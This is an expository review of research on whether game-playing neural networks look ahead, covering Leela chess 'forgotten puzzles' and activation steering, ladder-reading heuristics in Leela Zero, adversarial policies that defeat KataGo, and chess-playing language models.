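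Some signs of look-ahead are weaker in forgotten puzzles than in solved ones. The probe's accuracy is at most 79%, compared with 90% in solved puzzles. Probes on an untrained network also do worse on forgotten puzzles, so the gap may partly be because these moves are harder to predict. Two of the additional heads that Cruz had linked to look-ahead, L11H10 and L11H13, have no visible effect on forgotten puzzles, while L12H17 and L13H3 behave much like L12H12.

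These results make it unlikely that the look-ahead broke down, but they don't show that it produced the right answer in the intermediate layer. To test this, Sandmann and colleagues cut connections and read the policy after layer 13 instead of at the output. They used the 2,068 puzzles where look-ahead was present and the right move was still ranked first after layer 13.

| Connections cut | Right move loses its lead after layer 13 |
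|---|---|
| The look-ahead connection in L12H12 | 29.9% |
| All 4,095 other connections in L12H12 | 9.8% |
| Only the strongest other connection in L12H12 | 5.8% |
| The look-ahead connections in L12H12 and L13H3 | 44.4% |
| The strongest other connection in each of the two heads | 7.5% |

Each head partly compensates for the loss of the other, so removing both has a larger effect. Information about the 3rd move may also reach the 1st move's square by other routes, so these figures are lower bounds. They are the best evidence that Leela sometimes calculates an answer but doesn't play it.

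### A late preference for safe moves

Sandmann and colleagues propose that the last layers favour safe play, in the chess player's sense of guarding the king and avoiding risks, and that this overrides the combination. To measure such a preference, they used the terms of Stockfish 8's evaluation function, which the AlphaZero study had used as targets for its probes. Here the researchers didn't probe the activations at all. They looked at what each layer's favoured moves would do to the board:

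$$\Delta c_\ell = \sum_{m} \pi_\ell(m)\,\big(c(s_m) - c(s)\big)$$

In this formula, $\pi_\ell(m)$ is the probability that the policy read after layer $\ell$ gives to move $m$, $s$ is the present position, $s_m$ is the position after the move, and $c$ is a concept such as king safety. The concept is always scored from the moving player's point of view. If a layer's policy gives 70% to a move that improves king safety by 20 hundredths of a pawn and 30% to one that worsens it by 30, the layer's preference for king safety is $0.7 \times 20 - 0.3 \times 30 = 5$ hundredths of a pawn.

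The researchers computed this for 10,000 positions from engine games. Early and middle layers favour moves that create threats and expose the enemy king. From about layer 11, the policy increasingly favours moves that protect the player's own king and reduce the opponent's threats, and it favours attacking moves less. Playing strength rises steeply over the same layers, so in ordinary positions the shift towards caution is probably associated with better play.

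To test whether this shift causes the forgotten puzzles, they steered the network against it. For each concept and layer, they computed the direction in which a small change to the activations would most increase the final policy's preference for the concept. They averaged this direction over the 64 squares of 10,000 positions to get a single vector $\hat v$ of length 1, and added a multiple of it to every square:

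$$h'_\ell = h_\ell + \alpha\,\mathbb{E}\lVert h_\ell\rVert\,\hat v_{c,\ell}$$

The symbol $\alpha$ now stands for the strength of the steering relative to the average size of the activations at that layer. A negative value steers away from the concept. The best setting used $\alpha = -0.5$ after layer 13 to make the network give less weight to reducing the opponent's threats. This is a large change, half the average size of the activations.

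On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, steering with this setting raised the share Leela solved from 88.6% to 92.5%, a gain of 519 puzzles and a loss of 129. The researchers then applied the same setting to the forgotten puzzles, which they had not used to choose it. After they removed 53 puzzles that appeared in both sets, steering recovered 71.7% of the remaining 8,595. Random vectors helped far less. The researchers also split the general set in half at random 200 times, choosing the setting on one half and testing it on the other. The winning concept was always one of the four related to safety.

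### What the steering result supports

Puzzle solutions are usually forcing moves, so a vector that simply made Leela capture and check more often would also help it solve more puzzles. Sandmann and colleagues tested this by measuring how well each of 31 concepts separates captures, checks, sacrifices and quiet moves. Concepts that separate them better tend to steer better, with correlations of 0.37 and 0.45 on two measures of success. But three of the four safety-related concepts steer better than this relationship predicts, so a preference for captures and checks explains only part of the effect.

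A second result more specifically suggests a late override. Steering towards exposed enemy kings after layer 2 works almost as well as the best late setting, though Leela then fails 186 puzzles it previously solved. In the 240 forgotten puzzles that this recovers, the probability of the right move hardly changes in the intermediate layers, and about three quarters of the gain in log odds arises in the final layer. The early change apparently weakens whatever the final layer does against the right move, rather than helping Leela find it.

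The general puzzle set complicates the account. Steering there recovered 62.4% of the forgotten puzzles and 34.4% of those that no layer had solved. Given the 519 gains, these percentages imply that about 450 of Leela's roughly 1,140 failures were forgotten puzzles, and that nearly half of the gains came from puzzles that no layer had solved. In some of those, the right move may have ranked near the top without being first. Still, steering works on many puzzles where no right answer was visibly overridden, so recovering a puzzle doesn't prove that one was. We also can't tell from puzzles how much worse the steered network would play in ordinary games, where caution often helps.

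### Is the training objective to blame?

Leela's policy is trained to match the visit counts of a search, not to solve puzzles. If that search also favored the safe move, Leela would be playing as it was trained to. Sandmann and colleagues checked this by running the self-play search on every forgotten puzzle, with the settings used to generate the network's training data. The right move received 93.1% of the visits on average, and the most visits in 99.4% of the puzzles.

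If these positions had occurred in training, the target would have been the right move. In 77.5% of the forgotten puzzles, the policy read after layer 13 matches this target better than the output does. By the measure used in training, the last layer makes the policy worse in those puzzles, so the error lies in the network.

This rules out the target for each position as the cause, but not the training as a whole. The network uses the same parameters in every position, and training reduces the average error over the positions that occur in self-play. These puzzles come from human games and most likely never occurred there. A bias toward safe moves that is right much more often than it is wrong lowers the average error, so training will tend to produce it. On about 93% of the solved puzzles, the output matches the search better than layer 13 does. Although the last layer loses some solutions,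 the output's average error over both sets together is 0.98, compared with 1.21 for layer 13.

External search corrects most of these errors. The next table shows the share of forgotten puzzles in which Leela's full engine plays the right first move, using the policy from either the output or layer 13.

| Positions the search may examine | Policy from the output | Policy from layer 13 |
|---|---|---|
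| 1 | 0% by definition | 43.7% |
| 8 | 53.7% | 75.3% |
| 32 | 78.3% | 86.4% |
| 128 | 92.0% | 94.8% |
| 800 | 97.8% | 98.6% |
| 2,048 | 99.1% | 99.3% |

MCTS initially explores moves less if the policy rates them as unlikely, so it takes longer to find a sacrifice whose probability the last layer has lowered. Once the search reaches the position after the sacrifice, the value output usually indicates a win and can correct the policy's low rating, whereas a network playing without search has no such correction.

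### Could a heuristic supply the early answer?

In the mate-in-two example, the right move is already the most probable after layer 0. One round of attention can hardly work out a mate in two, and L12H12 acts twelve layers later. The right move probably leads because the policy after layer 0 favours queen captures, and it happens to be one. Four queen captures share 98% of the probability at that point, and the other three lose badly.

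At layer 12, the probability of the losing capture on h2 falls from 23% to 3%, and that of the winning capture rises to 88%. Look-ahead should have this effect, and the best-known look-ahead head is in this layer. So the network probably does calculate its answer in this example, but only from layer 12 on. Before that, a crude heuristic explains the winning capture's lead equally well.

A puzzle can count as forgotten even if look-ahead never supported the right move. The definition gives that move a chance to rank first at the input and at each of 14 layers, and layers that favour captures and checks will often rank it first without look-ahead. The same bias puts losing moves first, such as the queen check in the knight puzzle on g3, and later layers correctly drop those. Calling a dropped move an override requires evidence that look-ahead supported it.

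That evidence covers a limited share of the puzzles. The right move still leads after layer 13 in 3,781 of the 8,648, and the test doesn't apply to the other 4,867, where it has already lost its lead. When Sandmann and colleagues cut the look-ahead connections in L12H12 and L13H3 in all 3,781, the right move lost its lead in 32.2% of them, compared with 8.4% in the control. The test therefore showed that the earlier answer depended on these connections in about 1,200 puzzles, or 14% of the forgotten set, though some of those would have flipped anyway. The true share may be much higher because of the other routes.

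The value output gives another reason for doubt. As p.b. argued about composed problems, it should reflect a forced win if Leela has worked one out. On forgotten puzzles, it puts the player's winning chance at only 21.6% on average, compared with 63.0% on solved ones. In the mate-in-two position, it gives 1.4%, but 99.8% after the queen captures on f1.

Sandmann and colleagues explain the low figures by noting that the value of a position depends on how the player will continue:

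$$V(s) = \sum_m \pi(m \mid s)\, V(s_m)$$

The right-hand side averages the values of the positions that the possible moves lead to, weighting each by the move's probability under the policy. For forgotten puzzles it gives an average winning chance of 23.0%, close to the value output's direct estimate of 21.6%. The value output is therefore consistent with a player who usually misses the solution.

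But the training games were played using search, which finds the right move in nearly all of these puzzles, so an accurate estimate of how such games end should be much higher. The match suggests instead that both outputs miss the win. Reading the value output after layers 12 and 13 would help test this, because a calculated win should raise it temporarily before the final layer.

The experiments make it likely that a late preference for safety overrides a calculated solution in some of these puzzles, but they don't establish this for most of the 8,648. Sandmann and colleagues acknowledge that they can't say how the network implements this preference, and that Stockfish's terms, which cover only the position one move later, only roughly approximate whatever Leela represents. Forgotten puzzles also appear in four other Leela networks of various sizes, but the researchers ran the causal experiments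 on only one network. They also can't tell whether the effect comes from chess, from Leela's way of normalising its activations or from something more general.

### Predicting behaviour from a known mechanism

In the forgotten puzzles, Leela represents the mating line and its score for the first move depends on that line, yet it doesn't play the mate. Predicting its move reliably would also require knowing what else contributes to the score and how strongly, which nobody has described. A wrong move also doesn't show that Leela can't find the mate. When it retreats its queen to c8, the policy two layers earlier gives the winning move 88%. Sandmann and colleagues draw both conclusions and point to reports of similar late overrides in language models.

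The result also bears on whether Leela's look-ahead amounts to search. A search program that has found a forced mate gives it the highest possible value, so a preference for quiet moves cannot outweigh it. In Leela, the look-ahead seems to add support to a move, while signs of danger or material loss can reduce that support. The puzzle in which Cruz found two mates supporting the same first move also suggests that look-ahead works by adding support. Learned search, as defined, requires choosing between lines according to where they lead, but in some of the forgotten puzzles Leela represents where the best line leads and still chooses a different move.

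## Do Go networks read ahead?

In the chess puzzles, researchers tested for look-ahead over three to seven moves. In Go, a tactic called the ladder can produce a single forced line of about 60 moves, and it is one of the first things beginners learn to follow. Ladders are therefore a natural way to test whether a Go network works through future moves.

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on the intersections of a 19×19 grid, and the stones never move. Stones of one colour that touch along the lines form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its liberties. A player captures a group by filling its last liberty.

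### A short ladder

On a nine-by-nine Go board, with columns lettered A to J (skipping I) and rows numbered 1 to 9, White has a stone on F6, and Black has stones on F7, E6, F5 and G5. White's stone has one liberty left, G6, so White plays there to try to escape.

| Turn | White extends to | White's liberties | Black fills | Liberties left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | G6 | G7 and H6 | H6 | G7 |
| 2 | G7 | G8 and H7 | G8 | H7 |
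| 3 | H7 | H8 and J7 | J7 | H8 |
| 4 | H8 | H9 and J8 | H9 | J8 |
| 5 | J8 | J9 | J9 | None |

Black captures six stones after ten moves. On each turn before that, White must extend or lose the stones at once, and Black only has to pick the right one of two liberties.

If White already has a stone on H8 before the chase starts, the running stones connect to it at H7 on the third turn and have three liberties instead of two. Black can fill only one of them, so White gets away and Black is left with a string of weak stones. Go players call the stone on H8 a ladder breaker.

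On a full-size board, the stone that breaks a ladder can be 15 lines away. The chase needs four moves to advance one line diagonally, so reading a ladder from one corner to the opposite one requires looking about 60 moves ahead. *How LZ reads out ladders*, a Go forum post by xela, gives this figure.

Their length makes ladders a useful test. A 40-layer network that worked out one move per layer could not reach the end of a 60-move ladder, and it would need more layers for long ladders than for short ones. But the chase always follows the same diagonal band, so a network could skip working out the moves and just check whether a white stone lies along that band.

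### Ladder information in Leela Zero

*Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model* (Haoxing Du, 2023) studies how Leela Zero, an open-source Go program and the forerunner of the Leela chess engine, judges ladders. Its network is convolutional, with 40 blocks, 256 channels and 47 million parameters, and its policy learned to predict the results of MCTS. The input contains only the stones from the last eight time steps and whose turn it is, so the network has to judge ladders for itself.

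Du made 50 pairs of boards, each with the start of a ladder and Black to move. The two boards in a pair differed only in whether a single white stone broke the ladder. The policy gave the move that continues the ladder a typical probability of 39.7% when the stone did not break the ladder and 3.4% when it did.

To find where this difference arises, Du patched activations from the board with a breaker into the run on the board without one, and measured how much of the difference the patch reproduced:

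$$\text{effect} = \frac{\log p_{\text{patched}} - \log p_{\text{no breaker}}}{\log p_{\text{breaker}} - \log p_{\text{no breaker}}}$$

An effect of 0% means that the patch changed nothing, and 100% means that the network behaved as if the breaker were there.

Patching channel 118 in the first five blocks had an effect of 79.9%, enough to lower the probability of the ladder move from 39.7% to about 6%. The next most important channel had an effect of 15.7%. The patch to channel 118 replaced only 1,805 numbers, one for each point of the board in each of the five blocks.

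The judgement also appears almost as early as it can. As in AlphaZero's network, each block has two convolutions, so information about a distant stone travels two lines per block. In Du's example, it needs at least four blocks to reach the ladder move, and channel 118 already differs sharply between the two boards at that depth. A chase over that distance would take roughly 30 moves, but the first five blocks contain only ten convolutions, too few for a calculation that handles one move per convolution.

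Du concluded that Leela Zero reads ladders with simple heuristics and not by internal search, and two further observations support this. When Du moved a black stone to remove the ladder, channel 118 looked almost the same, although the policy changed completely. The channel therefore seems to register something about the stones along the diagonal, and other parts of the network must detect whether there is a ladder. Du also found that the network judged ladders much less accurately when they had already run longer than usual. A network that read ladders move by move should find those easier, because fewer moves remain. Du attributes the errors to the network having seen few long ladders in training, since players rarely play them out.

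Du hoped to find signs of search, but patching showed that the few channels that looked as if they were playing out the ladder had no causal role in the judgement. A researcher who relied on pictures of activations, or on probes, could easily have counted those channels as evidence of look-ahead.

Much of the mechanism remains unexplained:

- **How channel 118 forms.** Du identified 154 combinations of block and channel that contribute to it, but together they reproduced only 31.5% of the ladder effect, well short of the 79.9% from patching the channel itself.
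- **How the network recognises a ladder.** The experiments asked only how it detects a breaker once a ladder exists.
- **What happens after the fifth block.** The information spreads over many channels, and some late blocks push against the correct judgement. Du suggests that they may keep the network from becoming overconfident.

The study also focused mainly on one of the four directions a ladder can run. Two collaborators, Naomi Bashkansky and Oliver Hayman, found a similar early channel for each of the other three.

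The evidence against step-by-step reading is good for these ladders, but it doesn't extend far beyond them. The shortcut works best when the breaker is a single stone on the diagonal. Real breakers can be more complicated, for example when a stone beside the path helps only because it threatens one of the attacker's stones. A shortcut for ladders also doesn't rule out look-ahead in local fights, where no simple visual check gives the answer. And the difference between a heuristic and look-ahead is less clear here than in chess. If a signal meaning "White escapes from this point on" travels back along the diagonal two lines at a time, the network is using a heuristic, but one that compresses the result of eight forced moves into each block.

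### KataGo gets ladder results in its input

KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, uses ordinary code to play out ladders before each forward pass. The network's input then marks the stones that a ladder would capture, on the current board and the previous two, and the moves that would start a successful ladder. KataGo's skill at ladders is therefore not evidence of learned look-ahead, which is why Du chose the weaker Leela Zero.

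Even with this help, KataGo can misread ladders. sunshower's *KataGo Ladder Blindness* describes a game against Leela Zero in which KataGo, despite a large external search, entered a line that depended on a ladder and detected too late that the ladder didn't work.

Networks without such inputs learn ladders slowly. The developers of ELF OpenGo, another convolutional Go program modelled on AlphaZero, tested it on 100 ladder positions throughout training. According to their paper, as quoted in the forum thread *Elf OpenGo paper released*, the network still made mistakes late in training, and increasing the search from 1,600 to 6,400 simulations reduced but did not eliminate them. A network with a general procedure for following forced moves should have mastered ladders early, as people do.

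### The circular group

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) found a more serious weakness by training a program solely to beat KataGo, as described in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*. This adversary played against a fixed copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. It could run KataGo's network on any position to predict KataGo's replies, but it couldn't see the network's parameters. Its training used about 14% as much computation as KataGo's.

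The resulting adversarial program loses to human amateurs but beats KataGo. It lets KataGo build a large group that closes into a ring around some of the adversary's stones, then surrounds the ring from outside and captures it. KataGo's estimated chance of winning stays above 99% for most of the game, and it often detects the danger only one move before the capture.

The table gives win rates against several convolutional KataGo networks. A visit is one simulation of KataGo's external search. The results for the last two networks come from *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up by an overlapping team. From 2023 on, the researchers trained the adversary further against newer networks.

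| KataGo network | Visits per move | Games won by the adversary |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | No search | 100% |
| 2022 | 4,096 | 97.3% |
| 2022 | 1 million | 82% |
| 2022 | 10 million | 72% |
| May 2023 | 4,096 | 47% |
| May 2023 | 100,000 | 17.5% |
| December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |

The figures for 100,000, 1 million and 10 million visits come from only 40 or 50 games each, but the main result isn't in doubt. With 4,096 visits the 2022 network is already much stronger than any human, and 10 million visits take more than an hour per move on good home hardware. One member of the team, an expert Go player, learned the adversary's strategy by studying its games and used it without computer help to beat a top-ranked KataGo bot in over 90% of games. People have since beaten Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and other programs the same way.

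External search helps less than one might expect because it relies on the value network's evaluations. If the network rates a doomed ring as safe, the search is unlikely to defend it until the capture is close enough for the search to find.

For the same reason, losing to this attack doesn't show that a network lacks look-ahead. KataGo with ten million visits is certainly searching, and it still loses most of its games to the adversary. The attack does show that the network hasn't learned the rule for when a group is safe. What it learned gives the right answer on the groups that occur in self-play but fails on a shape that amateurs handle easily. The chess network that could hardly choose among moves on boards crowded with knights also failed far from its training data, but KataGo's adversary reaches its positions through legal play from an empty board.

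### What might go wrong inside

A group is permanently safe if it encloses two separate "eyes", empty points that the opponent can't fill. A commenter who has long experience of Go networks suspects, in a reply to Du's post, that KataGo miscounts eyes. Each part of a group might pass a partial count to its neighbours. In a ring-shaped group, the count could travel all the way round and include the same eye again, until the network counts two or more eyes. In training, groups with two or more eyes were almost always safe regardless of their surroundings, so the network would not have learned to check the result.

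This would in a sense be a learned algorithm, since it builds up an answer over many layers. But it would work on the current board, without representing any future move.

Nobody has tested this account with interventions. Wang and colleagues compared KataGo's activations on two positions that differ by one stone, one with a closed ring and one without. The activations were similar up to layer 25, but a few channels in layer 26 diverged clearly. A later network, trained on positions from the attack, differed from the old one in the same channels. These results suggest which channels to study, but the researchers didn't patch them to see whether KataGo's judgement would change.

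### Neither more training nor a transformer removed the weakness

From December 2022, KataGo's developers started a small share of its self-play games, at first 0.08%, from positions with circular groups. This stopped the original adversary almost completely, but new versions of the adversary found other rings that worked, as the table shows. Tseng and colleagues also trained a defender and an attacker against each other for nine rounds. The final defender beat the attackers from all earlier rounds, but the last attacker still won 42% of games against it at 65,536 visits.

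Another of their adversaries used a trap that doesn't involve a ring. KataGo gives away two stones as if it could capture one in return, but Go's rule against repeating an earlier position forbids the recapture. The adversary won 91% of games this way against the December 2023 network with 512 visits. The network's input marks moves that this rule forbids now, but not those it will forbid two moves later. KataGo's failure suggests that its network doesn't work through even this short exchange, at least in a shape where the rule rarely matters.

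All of these networks were convolutional, and KataGo's developer had suggested that this caused the weakness. To test this, Tseng and colleagues trained a Go player with a 16-layer vision transformer, a design borrowed from image recognition. It learned from its own games rather than KataGo's, and reached about the level of top professionals with 32,768 visits.

The transformer shared the weakness. An adversary fine-tuned against it won 78% of games even when the transformer used 65,536 visits. The original adversary, which had never played a transformer, won 2.5% of games against it at 512 visits. That is a low rate, but a surprising one because amateurs can beat this adversary. The transformer misjudged rings even on 11×11 boards. Tseng and colleagues conclude that convolutions are not the cause. They think self-play training is a likely cause, because a program that only plays itself may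 never have to defend a ring. They don't rule out that a much deeper transformer would do better.

A hybrid of convolutional and transformer blocks gave more encouraging results. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2025) compared a network of ten convolutional blocks with one in which three of the ten blocks were transformers, both trained on a million human games.

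| Test | Convolutional | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|
| Ladders judged correctly by a probe | 59.15% | 80.01% |
| Games lost to Wang's adversary from positions with a ring | 70.44% | 23.91% |

The second row is weak evidence about robustness to new attacks, because the adversary had trained against KataGo and had not adapted to the hybrid. KataGo also resisted the original adversary until someone trained that adversary further.

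The ladder result is ambiguous evidence of better reading, because attention also makes the shortcut easier. One attention step can connect the start of a ladder to a stone on the far side of the board. The probe predicted whether the chased stones escape, and Ju and colleagues counted unsure predictions as wrong, so 59% is further from guessing than it looks. They didn't test whether either network uses the information to choose its moves. In one ladder position, they show an attention map that links the first move of an escape to the distant stone the chased stones would reach. Jenner and colleagues found this kind of connection in Leela, but the Go example is a single case without an intervention.

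KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, released its first official version with transformer support in July 2026 and switched its self-play to transformers from late August. Its highest-rated network is now a transformer. No published test seems to show whether these networks are still vulnerable to the ring, so the latest good evidence is the 56% result against the May 2024 network.

### The chess tests have no counterpart in Go

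Nobody appears to have repeated the Leela chess tests on a Go network. The closest study is Du's, which Sandmann and colleagues cite for Go. Du read the policy after every block, much as they later did in chess. On two example boards, the moves the network finally favoured already stood out by block 10, although the policy as a whole came close to its final form only after block 30. Du did not look for a specific future move in the activations or test whether the choice of the present move depends on one.

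The patching experiment would be hard to interpret in a convolutional network. In chess, the evidence for look-ahead was that information about a distant piece passed through the square of a future move, even though attention could have carried it directly. In Leela Zero, which is convolutional, information about a ladder breaker has to cross the points in between whether or not the network is looking ahead, and the future moves would land on those same points. Overwriting the activations there would disrupt a simple check of the diagonal as much as a move-by-move reading of the ladder.

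KataGo's new transformers avoid this problem, but they may have two others. If their input still includes ladder results, researchers would have to test a tactic other than ladders. Earlier KataGo networks were also trained to predict the opponent's next move. If the transformers were too, a probe that finds the opponent's reply would partly be detecting what they were trained to predict. Researchers could compare Go with chess more fairly by training a small transformer without ladder results or opponent-move prediction, and testing it on captures that a diagonal check can't settle.

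## What do language models that play chess add?

Leela receives the board as input, attends in both directions and was trained on the results of a search. A language model that plays chess usually receives the moves so far as text, attends only to earlier tokens and is trained to predict the next one. Since the game is the same, researchers could change one of these features at a time and see whether look-ahead still occurs. So far they have mostly studied the more basic question of whether a network given only the moves keeps track of the board.

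### From a list of moves to a board

The first detailed answer came from Othello, where players place discs on an 8×8 board and flip any enemy discs they enclose in a line. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained Othello-GPT, a transformer with eight layers and about 25 million parameters, on 20 million games of random legal moves. Each token names a square, and nothing in the training data indicates that the squares form a board. On new games, the network's top choice was illegal only 0.01% of the time. Memorisation can't explain this, because the error rate was still only 0.02% when the researchers removed every training game that began with one of the four possible first moves.

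Small nonlinear probes classified squares as black, white or empty with an error rate as low as 1.7%, compared with about 26% in an untrained network. The researchers then adjusted the activations until the probe's output showed a different colour for one disc. The network's predictions changed to match the legal moves on the edited board, with an average of 0.12 errors per position. Measured against the same legal moves, its predictions without the edit had 2.7 errors.

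Linear probes trained to classify discs as black or white did much worse, with error rates above 20%. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that the network instead records whether a disc belongs to the player about to move. Linear probes for "mine", "yours" and "empty" reached 99.6% accuracy, and adding the corresponding vectors to the activations edited the network's representation of the board as effectively as the earlier method. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, report that seven language models, including LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, also learned the board layout from Othello moves.

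Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, extended this work to chess. He trained two networks, with 25 million and 50 million parameters, to predict the next character in 16 million human games from Lichess. The larger one made legal moves 99.8% of the time. It scored 64% against the weakest setting of Stockfish 16, which is rated about 1300, so its own rating would be about 1400.

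Linear probes identified the contents of a square with 99.6% accuracy in the larger network, compared with 75% in an untrained one. If errors on different squares were independent, the probes would still get all 64 squares right in only $0.996^{64} \approx 77\%$ of positions.

Karvonen also deleted a piece from the network's internal board without changing the text. He chose a piece the network was about to move, so only 41% of its original moves were legal on the edited board. After the deletion, 92% of the moves it made were legal on that board. The network therefore uses its internal board to choose moves, although the edits also blurred the positions of other pieces.

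Board tracking is less reliable in unusual games. *A Causal World Model Underlying Next Token Prediction* (2024) tested networks on random sequences of legal moves. In chess, they produced legal moves less often as the sequences grew from 10 to 40 moves.

### The present board and future boards

These probes and edits concern the board after moves already played. To look ahead, a network would have to represent something about the board after moves that haven't been played yet, such as the knight sacrifice and the pawn's capture. Training didn't reward Othello-GPT for learning this, because knowing where a move leads doesn't help predict random moves.

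*Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (2026) describes training for an easier case, where the input includes the future moves. A language model connected to a Leela network first learns to describe the current board, then to reconstruct the board that a given sequence of moves would produce.

These networks' method of computing the board may not transfer easily to imagined moves. An Othello game can last 60 moves, but Othello-GPT has only eight layers, so it can't update the board one move per layer. Nanda and colleagues found that attention heads in the first layer collect the squares that players have used. Some heads attend only to one player's moves, and the network also marks which discs the latest move flipped. Late in the game, it often computes the legal moves in an earlier layer than the complete board, so it probably has shortcuts that don't need the whole board.

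A commenter on the post *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* thinks that many separate rules of this kind may be close to the best such a network can do. For chess, Mei's *Understanding How Chess-Playing Language Models Compute Linear Board Representations* proposes an algorithm by which a transformer trained on game records computes the board. If a network combines all past moves in parallel, it may never learn a separate step for applying one move, and so would not have that step to reuse for looking ahead.

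A network that reads moves also has to use some of its layers to compute the board. The board probes are most accurate after layer 12 in Karvonen's 16-layer network and after layer 6 in the eight-layer network. Leela receives the board as input, so it can use all 15 layers to choose a move. A network that reads moves can start choosing before it finishes computing the board, but it has only a few layers left once the board is complete.

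### Predicting a player

Karvonen's networks learned to predict the moves people play, which are often not the best ones. Estimating the players' skill helps with this prediction. A linear probe on the larger network could tell players rated below 1550 from those above 2050 with 90.5% accuracy, compared with 69.3% for one on an untrained network.

This estimate affects how well the network plays. When games began with 20 random moves, the larger network scored 16.7% against the weakest Stockfish, and the probe classified 99.4% of such games as played by weak players. Karvonen then computed the average difference in activations between games by strong and weak players and added it to the network's activations, and the score rose to 43.2%. The network had apparently been predicting weak moves although it could play better ones. *Mixture of Masters* (2026) likewise describes chess language models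 as adapting to the quality of the moves so far.

A network might work out the knight sacrifice and still give it a low probability, because most players with the estimated rating would miss it. As with Leela's forgotten puzzles, a wrong answer would not show that the network had failed to calculate, and a test for look-ahead would have to allow for this.

### The effect of text input and one-way attention

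Junkin and Nathanson (2025), in *Causal Masking on Spatial Data*, compared three networks that differ in their input and in the direction of attention. Two were small and trained from scratch, and the third was a 1.3-billion-parameter version of the language model Llama.

| Network | Input | Attention | Plays Stockfish's top move | Estimated Elo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | Board as text | To all tokens | Over 60% | 2680 |
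| Llama | Board as text | To earlier tokens only | About 58% | 2630 |
| Small | List of moves | To earlier tokens only | 40% | About 2000 |

The results suggest that restricting attention reduces performance only slightly and that replacing the board with a list of moves reduces it much more. But the networks differ in other ways. Llama was larger, had already trained on ordinary text, and received a list of legal moves with each position. The network given moves instead of a board trained on a different set of games, in which a full-strength Stockfish played White against engines of varying strength. Junkin and Nathanson trained each network only once, so part of the difference could be due to chance.

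One-way attention would change how look-ahead has to work, even if it hardly affects strength. The usual text format lists the board from the eighth rank down to the first, so g6 comes before h4. In the knight puzzle, Leela's head L12H12 moves information from h4 to g6. A network that attends only to earlier tokens can't do this, so it would have to combine the information at a later token, such as the one where it starts to write its move.

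Text can also contain shortcuts that a board doesn't. Chess notation marks a check with a plus sign, although the position is enough to work out that it is check. The post *Interpretability of SAE Features Representing Check in ChessGPT* reports that removing this sign substantially changes the behaviour of Karvonen's network. The network has internal features for being in check, and activating them makes it much more likely to move its king, but it seems to rely partly on the sign to detect the check.

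### Search written out as text

A language model can also look ahead by writing down future moves. Schultz, Adamek and colleagues (2024), in *Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models*, trained a transformer with 2.7 billion parameters on text from four board games. Given a position and a move, the model can write the next position. It can also list the legal moves with an estimated winning chance for each, and then name the best one. It wrote the next position correctly almost every time in chess puzzles, and in 99.6% of cases on randomly generated boards unlike those in training.

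The researchers then trained it further on search trees written as text. The prompt sets the depth of the tree and the number of moves to try at each point. The model's response follows a fixed procedure:

1. It writes down the present position and rates the legal moves.
2. It takes one of the best-rated moves, writes out the position that follows, and rates the opponent's replies.
3. It continues to the required depth, then goes back and tries the other moves in the same way.
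4. It passes the values back up the tree, assuming that each side picks its best move, and names its final choice.

In one example, the model's first choice was a move to d6. After writing out three moves and the replies to them, it switched to a capture on g6, the only winning move. Across positions, it produced a tree of the requested shape 99.6% of the time, and it played better when asked to write a larger tree. In these games, the researchers stopped play once either side had an advantage of 12 pawns, because the model sometimes moved aimlessly in won positions.

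Schultz and colleagues call this "internal search" because no outside program controls it. They also tested external search, using the model both to rate moves for MCTS and to work out the next position. This raised the model's rating from 2923 to 2988 with 100 simulations per move and to 3209 with 2,000. These ratings are on a different scale from those in DeepMind's earlier tournament, where the network of Ruoss and colleagues was rated 2299 rather than 2926. Schultz and colleagues warn that the ratings for external search are inaccurate, because the model would be too slow for the blitz games on which the scale is based.

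Written search differs from search inside a forward pass because the model runs once for every token and can read everything it has already written. It can store a future board in the text, so the number of layers doesn't limit the number of steps. The text also shows researchers which lines the model considered. They could change one value in the written tree and check whether the final move changes, which is much simpler than finding the right activation in Leela.

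This model does compare lines of play by where they lead, but people designed the procedure and wrote it out in the training examples, using values from Stockfish. The result shows that a transformer can carry out a search when it can write out the steps. It doesn't show that a network trained only on good moves would learn to search, or that a single forward pass could carry out the search.

In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters on human games. For each puzzle, they sampled several continuations from such a model, rather than from an engine, and merged them into a tree. They then trained some models to write this tree before giving the solution and, for comparison, trained others on the solution moves alone.

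At every model size, training on the moves alone improved the success rate on the first attempt. Given 16 attempts at each puzzle, larger models did better when trained on the written trees, especially on harder puzzles. The trees seem to help these models consider a wider range of moves. Shen and colleagues then used reinforcement learning, rewarding a model only if it found every move of the solution. On easy puzzles, this mostly strengthened moves the model already preferred. On hard ones, it sometimes brought out correct moves that the model had almost never produced, but it also reinforced wrong ones.

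### How well general-purpose models play

Most general-purpose language models play far worse than the models above, which were trained specifically on board games. In *LLM CHESS* (2025), the best model reached a rating of 758 on a scale based on chess.com, about the level of an average player there. Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, did best. Other models struggled to win more games than they lost. Some lost every game because they made too many invalid moves or took too many turns in the conversation.

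*ChessArena* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2026) counts illegal moves separately from badly formatted answers. The table shows results from its 2025 preprint. "Standard", "blindfold" and "blitz" are three of *ChessArena*'s modes of play.

| Model and mode | Receives a list of legal moves? | Unreadable answers | Illegal moves | Legal moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3, standard | No | 51.1% | 1.6% | 47.3% |
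| o3, blindfold | No | 7.4% | 2.1% | 90.6% |
| Doubao-Seed-1.6-Thinking, standard | Yes | 2.1% | 0.3% | 97.6% |
| Doubao-Seed-1.6-Thinking, standard | No | 16.9% | 8.7% | 74.4% |
| Qwen3-8B-Chess, blitz | Yes | 0.2% | 0.2% | 99.6% |
| Qwen3-8B-Chess, blitz | No | 0.0% | 30.7% | 69.3% |

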